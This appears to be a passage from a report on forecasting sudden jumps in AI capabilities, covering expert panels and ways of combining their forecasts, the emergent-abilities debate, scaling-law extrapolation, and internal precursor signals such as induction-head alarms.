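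LEAP asks for quantiles instead, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. This works well for the middle of the range, but a jump would lie in the outer quarter, where the answers don't show how the probability is spread. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the curves they fit to these answers depend on assumptions, especially about the tails. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a comparison of question formats with 1,147 participants, also used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which reach further into the tails but not far enough for an event with a 2% chance. The surest way to capture such an event is to also ask directly for the probability of the jump, and to let people answer in fractions of a percent.

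### Reasons, second answers and a record

Each answer should come with a short written reason. If two people both say 5%, but one is thinking of a new optimiser and the other of AI agents running thousands of small experiments, the total probability of a jump should perhaps be closer to 10%.

The organisers then show everyone the full set of answers under code names, the group discusses them, and each person answers again in private. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree. Private answers matter because they reduce social pressure, which *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) found to be the main strength of this kind of procedure.

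Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Taking the median would also have kept the outlier from distorting the result, but nobody would then have found out whether that expert knew something the others didn't.

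Finally, the organisers should store the exact question, both sets of answers, the reasons and the method of combining the answers before anyone knows the outcome. LEAP also ties part of its rewards to accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one such rule, but when the real chance of an event is 10%, it penalises a forecast of 0% only slightly more on average than a forecast of 10%. The money is therefore a weak incentive to think hard about rare events.

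### Five designs and what they cost

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. For the third, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in 2022. They offered each person $50, after a trial showed that payment substantially raised the response rate, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. Each person saw only some of the questions, so each of the 39 tasks got about 250 estimates of when AI would be able to do it. A survey like this is good for finding out what researchers think and how fast their opinions change, but respondents spend little time on each answer and never hear each other's arguments.

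Delphi panels and IDEA, a method derived from them, are smaller and slower. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the two rounds take another two to six weeks for up to 30 questions. Volunteers can take part by email, so almost any organisation can afford it, though Jiang and colleagues found people more engaged on video calls. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets in early studies. IDEA is the natural choice for a company or ministry with one decision to make and little data.

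The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was for people who disagree deeply. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 169 forecasters, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. About half were superforecasters and half experts. They forecast alone, then argued in teams and tried to persuade one another. This kind of tournament can show why two groups disagree about a remote risk, but few busy researchers will spend months on one, and a question about next year's models could be out of date before the tournament ends.

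In LEAP's first three waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered five or six questions a month. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, which would come to $678,000 a year if all of them answered everything. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years towards the panel. Paying for a panel lets the Forecasting Research Institute question the same people again. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which repeated a question from the first to see how views had changed. Some people drop out, however, and the number of experts who completed the survey fell 23% between the first and second waves.

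In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a share costs 8 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 12% can expect to gain 4 cents by buying it, and such purchases push the price towards the traders' combined view. Markets run continuously, react to news within minutes and cost little to operate, though the organiser may have to put up money to attract traders.

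Prediction markets are poorly suited to unlikely events several years away. Suppose a share that pays $1 if a jump happens by 2029 costs 2 cents, and a trader is sure that the real chance is 0.5%. The trader can pay 98 cents for a share that pays $1 if there is no jump, for an expected gain of 1.5 cents over three years. A savings account would pay more, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. When the market price implies a 2% chance, traders may therefore believe the real chance is anywhere from 2% to almost zero.

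| Design | People | Duration | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 | One questionnaire | $50 a person | Opinion across a profession |
| IDEA panel | 10–20 | 1–5½ months | Organisers' time | One decision with little data |
| XPT | 169 | 4 months | Participants' time | Explaining deep disagreements |
| LEAP | About 1,800 | Monthly | Up to $2,000 a year per expert | Following changes of view |
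| Prediction market | Anyone who trades | Continuous | Money to attract traders | Questions that settle soon |

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys ask about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents give the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, or within 10, 20 and 40 years for the most general question. Either way, the researchers fit a curve to each person's three points and then average the curves.

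AI Impacts randomly assigns half its respondents to name years for given probabilities and the other half to name probabilities for given years, so the two groups should agree. In 2023 they differed by 17 years on when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named years reached a 50% chance in 2040, while those who named probabilities reached it in 2057. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the first of these surveys, found a similar effect in all its prediction questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that people who named years in a 2019 survey gave 57% shorter timelines. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts averages the two.

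A second, even bigger gap appeared between respondents who were asked about all tasks and those who were asked about all occupations. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the medians in the 2016 survey were 45 years away for tasks and 120 for occupations.

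Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

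The effect can be enormous for very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence. Those who first saw example odds for other rare events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

An organiser can use these effects as a check by asking the same panellist both "What training time has a 5% chance of being beaten?" and "How likely is a time below 12.5%?" If the first answer is 10% and the second is 1%, they contradict each other, because the second should be at least 5%. The panellist can then resolve the contradiction before the second round. Contradictions are common even among specialists. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, though an event can't become less likely to have happened by a later date.

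### Combining the answers

Suppose four panellists put the chance of the training-time jump at 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 14%, and the median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 7.5%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Each probability p is converted to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 0.667. The fourth root of their product is 0.0792, which converts back to a probability of 0.0792/1.0792, or 7.3%.

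A precaution worth taking at any probability above 10% would go ahead under the first rule but not under the other two. The table also shows how the results change when one answer changes, and that the choice of rule matters little when everyone thinks the event is about as likely as not.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 14% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
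| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 80% | 24% | 7.5% | 11% |
| 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% | 51% | 52.5% | 51% |

Forecasts of rare events often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, so different rules for combining them can give very different results. The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast and barely changes whether the lowest is 1% or 0.01%. The geometric mean is sensitive to both ends, and a single forecast of 0% makes it zero. If the event would be very damaging, the choice of rule can double or halve the expected harm. A jump that would cost $1 billion has an expected cost of $140 million at a probability of 14% and $73 million at 7.3%.

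The right way to combine the answers depends on why the panellists disagree. If one of the four understands the matter and nobody can tell which, each has one chance in four of being right, and the mean is correct. If all four have seen much the same evidence and misjudge its strength at random, sometimes doubling the odds and sometimes halving them, the geometric mean of the odds cancels the errors out. The median is a safe choice when some answers may be careless, but it ignores the 40% from the one person who has seen the new method work, which is a serious drawback when forecasting capability jumps. The mean of the second-round answers is probably the better default here, provided whoever gave the outlying answer has had to explain it to the others.

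More elaborate rules give extra weight to people who seem likely to forecast well, for example because they give fuller reasons or are willing to change their minds. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many such rules on three sets of real forecasts. Most did better than the simple mean or the median, but most performed about as well as one another. Weighting people by their past accuracy is attractive in principle, but measuring anyone's skill at estimating probabilities takes many test questions.

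Averaging experts' ranges can hide a possible jump. Suppose one panellist's 90% range for a benchmark score next year is 35% to 45%, and another, who expects a jump, says 70% to 90%. IDEA normally averages the limits, which gives 52.5% to 67.5%, a range that overlaps neither panellist's. Pooling their full probability distributions keeps both peaks. LEAP pools forecasts this way to measure uncertainty, and found that about half of the variation came from experts' doubts about their own forecasts and half from disagreement between experts. Hemming and colleagues chose averaging because it is simple, but acknowledge that it did worse than combining full distributions in two large comparisons.

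### METR's pilot study on a threefold acceleration

In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, so it concerned an acceleration rather than a one-off jump. The panel had 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI, but only about five had a background in AI research or a related degree, so they do not represent AI researchers in general.

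METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines bigger training runs and better algorithms in one number. The comparison between an old model and a new one assumes a team that has only the algorithms of the old model's time and about three months to adapt them to more computation. The growth in effective compute is how many times the old model's training computation this team would need to match the new model. If the new model used twice the computation, and its algorithms needed half as much as the old ones for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

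The event happens if effective compute grows by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in all. A two-year period would then qualify if compute grew a thousandfold in each year, or a hundredfold in the first and ten-thousandfold in the second. A thousandfold year followed by a hundredfold one would fall short, because total growth would be only a hundred-thousandfold. The last period that could qualify starts at the beginning of 2027.

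The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They saw more scope in improvements that developers make after pretraining.

METR then asked for the same probability, assuming that certain events had already happened. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. Both groups' estimates changed little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected this to happen by 2027. One wrote that the tasks were few and unchanging, so developers would train for the test, and another wrote that they captured too little of the novelty and open-ended planning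 that research requires. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The experts and superforecasters no longer agreed when METR asked about consequences. It asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can. The superforecasters were divided about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow the effects.

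These medians could easily have come out differently, because there were only 18 respondents and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. The conditional questions have more lasting value because they show that a test made of month-long research projects would be worth building.

It will also be hard to say whether the event has happened. Nobody can run the old algorithms on a million times more computation to see what they would have achieved. Text prediction is the usual measure, but METR rejected it because it misses gains from training models to reason. METR proposed instead that a hypothetical panel of experts judge the models' relative economic value. Two such panels could well disagree about a factor of two or three. METR has since estimated the acceleration at one company, Anthropic, but that would not settle a question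 about the whole field.

### Developments that nobody on the panel has thought of

A panel can only estimate the probability of a development that someone has described. In early 2022, most experts qualified to answer a question about chain-of-thought prompting would not have understood it. Adding panellists may not help, because people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of r, then n panellists provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, twenty panellists provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones.

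The 2023 survey may contain an example of a shared mistake. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, about 24 years earlier.

AI forecasters would be a cheap way to enlarge a panel. *The Copier Line* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, objected that the human scores dated from July 2024. Whoever is right, models trained on much the same text probably share many errors, so ten of them should not be counted as ten independent opinions.

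One partial remedy is to include "something not listed" among the answers. A market on the play-money site Manifold, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, copied LEAP's question and offered ten ranges that together covered everything up to 50%, plus "Other". "Other" could therefore only mean more than half of all working hours, and it stood at 20%, higher than any of the ranges.

It is better to ask experts for the total probability of a jump before showing them any list of causes. In a 1978 experiment, people who judged why a car might fail to start barely noticed when psychologists left major causes off the list. Suppose a panel first gives a 12% chance that the training record will jump for any reason. It then gives 4% to a new optimiser, 3% to better hardware use and 2% to AI agents searching for improvements, counting only the main cause in each case. That leaves 3% for causes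 nobody has named. If the named causes add up to the full 12%, the organiser should ask why the panel is so sure its list is complete. The historical base rate is a useful check on the total because it includes jumps that nobody at the time foresaw.

### What laboratory staff know

Sometimes a development is already known, but only to people who cannot talk about it. Anthropic's employees had been using Claude Mythos Preview for more than a month before the company announced it. A panel of outsiders that met in March 2026 to discuss AI and hacking would not have known about the model, the most important development for its discussion.

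Inviting laboratory staff is of limited help. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, and even a sudden change in their forecasts could reveal a secret. They may also have a financial stake in how fast people think AI is improving. In LEAP's first three waves, differences between the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. But only 20 of the 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show whether insiders forecast better.

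Organisers can at least keep insiders' answers anonymous and report them as a separate group, if that group is large enough to hide individuals. A developer could record and seal its own forecasts before each large training run, then publish them with the model. This would give outsiders no early warning, but it would show them whether the developer had predicted the new abilities.

Conditional questions offer another way around secrecy, because outsiders can say in advance what they would conclude if a hidden fact came to light. In METR's pilot, the median superforecaster's estimate rose from 8% to 18% on the assumption that AI could do month-long research projects. Suppose that forecaster gives such a result a 30% chance. That case contributes 0.3 × 18%, or 5.4 of the 8 percentage points. The remaining 2.6 points must come from the other 70% of cases, which implies a probability of about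 3.7% if the result does not appear. A ministry that already had both conditional estimates would know how to respond when the news arrived.

People do not always change their minds as they said they would, but organisers can check by asking them again once the results are known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work in biology. The respondents predicted the results and said how different results would affect their estimates of biological risk. The models helped less than most respondents had expected, and the researchers then asked everyone for their risk estimates again.

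## Predicting sudden gains from smaller models and earlier training

A developer planning a large training run can test its smaller models first, then test checkpoints of the large model during training. If skills grow smoothly, these tests should reveal a jump before it happens and give forecasters firmer evidence than a panel's judgement. But the tests may reveal nothing if skills appear all at once. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which is the case.

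### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. Scores on simple arithmetic stayed near zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 operations for GPT-3 and about 10^23 for Google's LaMDA. Some techniques also helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, helped only those trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

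"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that nobody could have predicted certain sudden gains by extrapolating from smaller models. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM, which had much the same design but three times as many parameters, later did better than chance.

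The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the scoring often creates the jump. As with an agent that must get every step of a long task right, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p^n if the grader accepts only a perfect answer of n tokens. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Average tokens right out of 10 | Whole answer right |
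|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The model gets about two more tokens right in the bottom row than in the top row, but its score rises more than eightfold. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 60% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero more often than not.

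Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models in the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps in multiplication and addition turned into steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they created a jump in image-recognition networks by counting a success only when the network classified every image in a set correctly.

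The jumps still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an exploit that is 90% correct usually fails. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that Wei and others answered that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The calculation does offer a forecast. If the error per token has halved with each new model, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the next model should have an error of 2.5% and a score of about 78%. But this works only where the grader can compare answers token by token, which is difficult for proofs or long programs that can be correct in many forms.

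The calculation also can't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed these to scoring that gives a model no credit until it assigns the right option the highest probability. When they instead scored LaMDA on the probability it gave to each option, its jumps disappeared. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found a sudden rise on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, when they measured the probability of the correct answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same for MMLU and a Chinese exam, with improvement starting only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

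Scoring therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their results do not rule out real emergent abilities.

### Abilities that appear at random points in training

Better evidence comes from looking inside models as they learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models with 154 published checkpoints from each training run. They used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed in their seed, the random number that sets a model's starting weights.

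They tested four simple skills:

- copying a string that has already appeared once
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something

For each skill they gave the model a single prompt and measured the probability of the correct next token. Because this measure is continuous, strict scoring cannot have created the jumps. The probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied widely between runs of the same size. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all twenty models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also tended to learn earlier.

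The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on earlier ones. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Copying a string requires at least two patterns, one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the matching place in the earlier text.

To test whether these attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the last checkpoint without the skill and replaced some of its patterns with those from the next checkpoint, leaving its weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain, which shows that the earlier checkpoint lacked little else needed for the skill. The researchers chose those heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that these particular heads matter in general.

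Artificial tasks showed the same pattern. In one, a small model had to predict 16 bits, each depending on 8 of the 16 bits before it. It made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Longer inputs made the relevant bits harder to find, even when the rule stayed the same. Skills that depend on finding a few relevant details in a long text may therefore be especially likely to appear suddenly, though nobody has tested this on large models.

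For a forecaster, the randomness matters as much as the abruptness. Suppose a skill appears in 10% of training runs at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that trains one very large model sees only one outcome, so even a perfect formula could give it only the probability that the model will have the skill.

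Benchmark scores can still improve gradually. Baherwani and colleagues found that performance on different prompts for the same skill jumped at different times, so the overall score on a test with thousands of questions would average out many small jumps. Their models were also tiny by current standards, and the skills were elementary.

Another study of small models, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), found sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Krakauer and colleagues would consider this kind of evidence more relevant than a jump in scores. In their view, a claim of emergence needs evidence that a system has reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description of it, whether or not the change was abrupt.

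*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that testing a checkpoint gives limited assurance about the finished model. A dangerous skill could emerge within a few days of further training, even if the loss hardly changed.

### Extrapolating loss and converting it to a score

The most common method of prediction has two stages, because loss is easier to predict than skill:

1. Train several small models and tune the settings of each one, such as how fast it learns.
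2. Fit the scaling law L = E + a/C^b to the best loss at each size.
3. Fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on the task.
4. Extrapolate the loss to the planned run and read the expected score off the second curve.

The third step fails if every model so far scores at chance. Suppose loss follows L = 1.7 + 1/C^0.05 exactly, and the score on a four-option test stays at 25% until loss falls below 2.45, then rises by two percentage points for every further drop of 0.01.

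| Computation | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.49 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | 49% |

A developer that has trained only the three smallest models can predict the next two losses perfectly. But its data contain no information about where the threshold lies, and the natural forecast for both scores is 25%.

Once smaller models are above chance, the method can predict the performance of much larger ones. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance, which extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 in computation. Such successes are not typical, however. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend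 completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews several more elaborate formulas and likewise describes reliable prediction of task scores as an unsolved problem.

Even the loss is hard to predict from small models if they are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They could not fit a usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Good settings are also harder to find for smaller models. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer that tunes its small models carelessly will therefore misjudge the law's slope and can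 mistake bad tuning for a property of the method.

Loss is a good guide to skill within one family of models that shares a recipe, but a poor one across families. Researchers disagree about how well loss tracks skill, though their results fit this pattern. The 2026 study relies on earlier findings that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, which differed in both their data and their later training. The rank correlation between loss on ordinary web text and scores on hard reasoning tests was only 0.36, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

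### Using a smoother score

Another approach is to find a measure that moves before the final score does. Patel and colleagues used the fact that a model may follow an expert's solution long before it can produce one. Their procedure is cheap because the model only reads and doesn't have to write anything:

1. Collect worked solutions to the task, from people or from a stronger model.
2. Run each solution through the model being tested, and record how well it predicts each token, for instance whether the expert's token was among its top five guesses.
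3. Average these results, giving more weight to informative tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model is unsure.
4. Fit a curve relating this average to the task score at early checkpoints, and use it to predict the score later.

They built 80 such measures and chose among them using only the early part of training. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they fitted the curves on checkpoints up to step 80,000 and used them to predict scores at the final checkpoint, step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on computation.

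The new measure did not always predict scores better than loss did. On one set of easy science questions, predictions from loss were off by 0.1 points and those from the new measure by 4.9. All ten tests were fairly simple. On harder reasoning tests, the researchers showed that the measure followed a smooth curve over about a fourfold increase in computation, but they did not forecast the scores. All of these extrapolations come from a single model family.

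The same idea works across the largest gap in computation when forecasters only need to know which option is better. Patel and colleagues correctly ranked more than 85% of pairs of training datasets using models with about 1/100,000 of the target's computation, even though models that small could barely answer the test questions.

A simpler way to get a smoother score is to let the model try each problem many times. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 questions and one attempt each will probably record no successes, but 10,000 attempts will produce about ten. If the success rate is 0.01% for the smallest model, 0.1% for the next and 1% for the one after, a reasonable guess for the fourth is around 10%. This method requires a reliable grader that is cheap to run, so it suits mathematics and exploits better than persuasion.

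### Combining the results of public models

Forecasters outside the laboratories usually can't train a series of models or see a developer's checkpoints. Observational scaling laws let them use already released models instead. They collect benchmark scores for many models, summarise each model's general ability in one number or a few, and fit an S-shaped curve relating that ability to the score on the task of interest. Separately, they estimate how ability grows with computation in each model family.

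Suppose four public models have ability scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130, and solve 2%, 6%, 16% and 36% of the problems on a hacking test. The odds of solving a problem roughly triple with every 10 points. If the next model is expected to reach 140, extending this trend gives a forecast of about 62%. A straight line through the last two results would give 56%, and one fitted to all four would give a lower figure.

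As Patel and colleagues point out, the method mainly requires that a broad range of models already score above chance. It can predict how fast a skill will improve once it has appeared, but is little help in predicting when it will appear. It also treats differences in training data and methods as noise, although a new training method may be what the forecaster is worried about.

Patel and colleagues' measure can help compare models across families. They used four benchmarks to learn how to combine their 80 measures, then ranked the 18 reasoning models on two others. The rank correlation with the real scores averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss. But the method ranks existing models and doesn't predict future ones.

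### Fine-tuning smaller models to bring the threshold forward

Snell and colleagues worked on the hardest case, in which every available model is at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the skill appear at a higher loss, and therefore in a weaker model. More examples move the threshold further. Their method measures this shift and works backwards:

1. Take a series of checkpoints from a small model that cannot yet do the task.
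2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, from a few hundred up to the full set.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these thresholds and extend it down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt.

The curve has the form threshold = k × (log D)^α + c, where D is the number of examples and k, α and c are constants. In the simplest case α is 1. Suppose the skill appears at a loss of 2.3 with 4,000 examples, 2.2 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 250. Each fourfold cut lowers the threshold by 0.1. Going from 250 examples to 5 is a fiftyfold cut, which lowers it by another 0.28, so an ordinary prompt should start to work at a loss of about 1.82. The scaling law for loss then gives the computation needed to reach that loss.

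The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They used only versions with 3 billion parameters to predict when skills would appear in those with 7 billion and 13 billion. The furthest ahead they could predict, measured in computation, was:

| Test | Furthest successful prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
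| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. That standard is not very strict, since in their own forecast for a harder coding test, a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponded to expanding LLaMA 2 from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. With all their data, though, most predictions came much closer than 0.1. Nobody can check the coding forecast, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

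A factor of four is still useful because it can cover the step from a trial run to the real one. The main drawback is having to collect training examples of the skill. For a dangerous skill, the team would also be deliberately creating models that have it, and would need to secure them. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills at once.

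### Watching for a precursor inside the model

The last method is to look for an internal change that comes before the skill. The best-understood example is induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Levent Alpöge" appears in a passage and "Levent" appears again later, a model that has learned induction predicts "Alpöge". One attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses this to find the earlier "Levent" and copy what followed it.

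The attention head that looks back at the previous token forms before the model learns induction. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer learned induction abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. This order suggests a warning system in which forecasters watch for the earlier head and predict that induction will follow.

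In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this idea as a forecast, with an alarm rule, a stated interval and a count of false alarms. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The alarm went off when the score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. Howe counted induction as present when the model predicted repeated text much better than new text at two consecutive tests.

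Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The rank correlation between the time of the alarm and the time of the skill was 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, because it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe insists on reporting lead time as well as correlation because the two rules would look equally good on correlation alone.

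Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new runs. If the alarm went off at step 5,500, for example, the rule predicted that induction would appear between steps 6,325 and 6,625. The interval contained the actual step in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

#### The trap language

A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. Howe built 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe suspected that this test was too easy, since keeping track of the previous token in that language had little use except for learning induction.

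Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous token directly helped predict the next one. This made the warning head useful even in models that could never learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible.

Before running the test, Howe had prepared a stricter rule that required both the internal signal and some early improvement in the model's ability to repeat text. This rule raised no false alarms in the trap language, ranked the ten runs that learned induction in exactly the right order, and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, since early improvement also set off false alarms in two runs.

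Across both languages, the properly designed rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. With so few runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if few of the monitored skills were about to appear.

#### How far the result reaches

The 975-step lead depended on the speed of training. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, the gap between the alarm and the skill more than doubled. Halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect. The alarm's relative timing was more stable. Over 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the skill, so the skill appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the alarm.

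Howe settled on a new rule before testing it at a new learning rate. It predicted that the skill would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm's step, and it was right in all five runs. The new rule is safer but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a range of almost 1,400 steps, compared with 300 under the old rule. If the same proportion held in a large training run, the alarm for a skill that appeared on day 60 would go off on about day 51, leaving enough time to pause the run or prepare extra tests.

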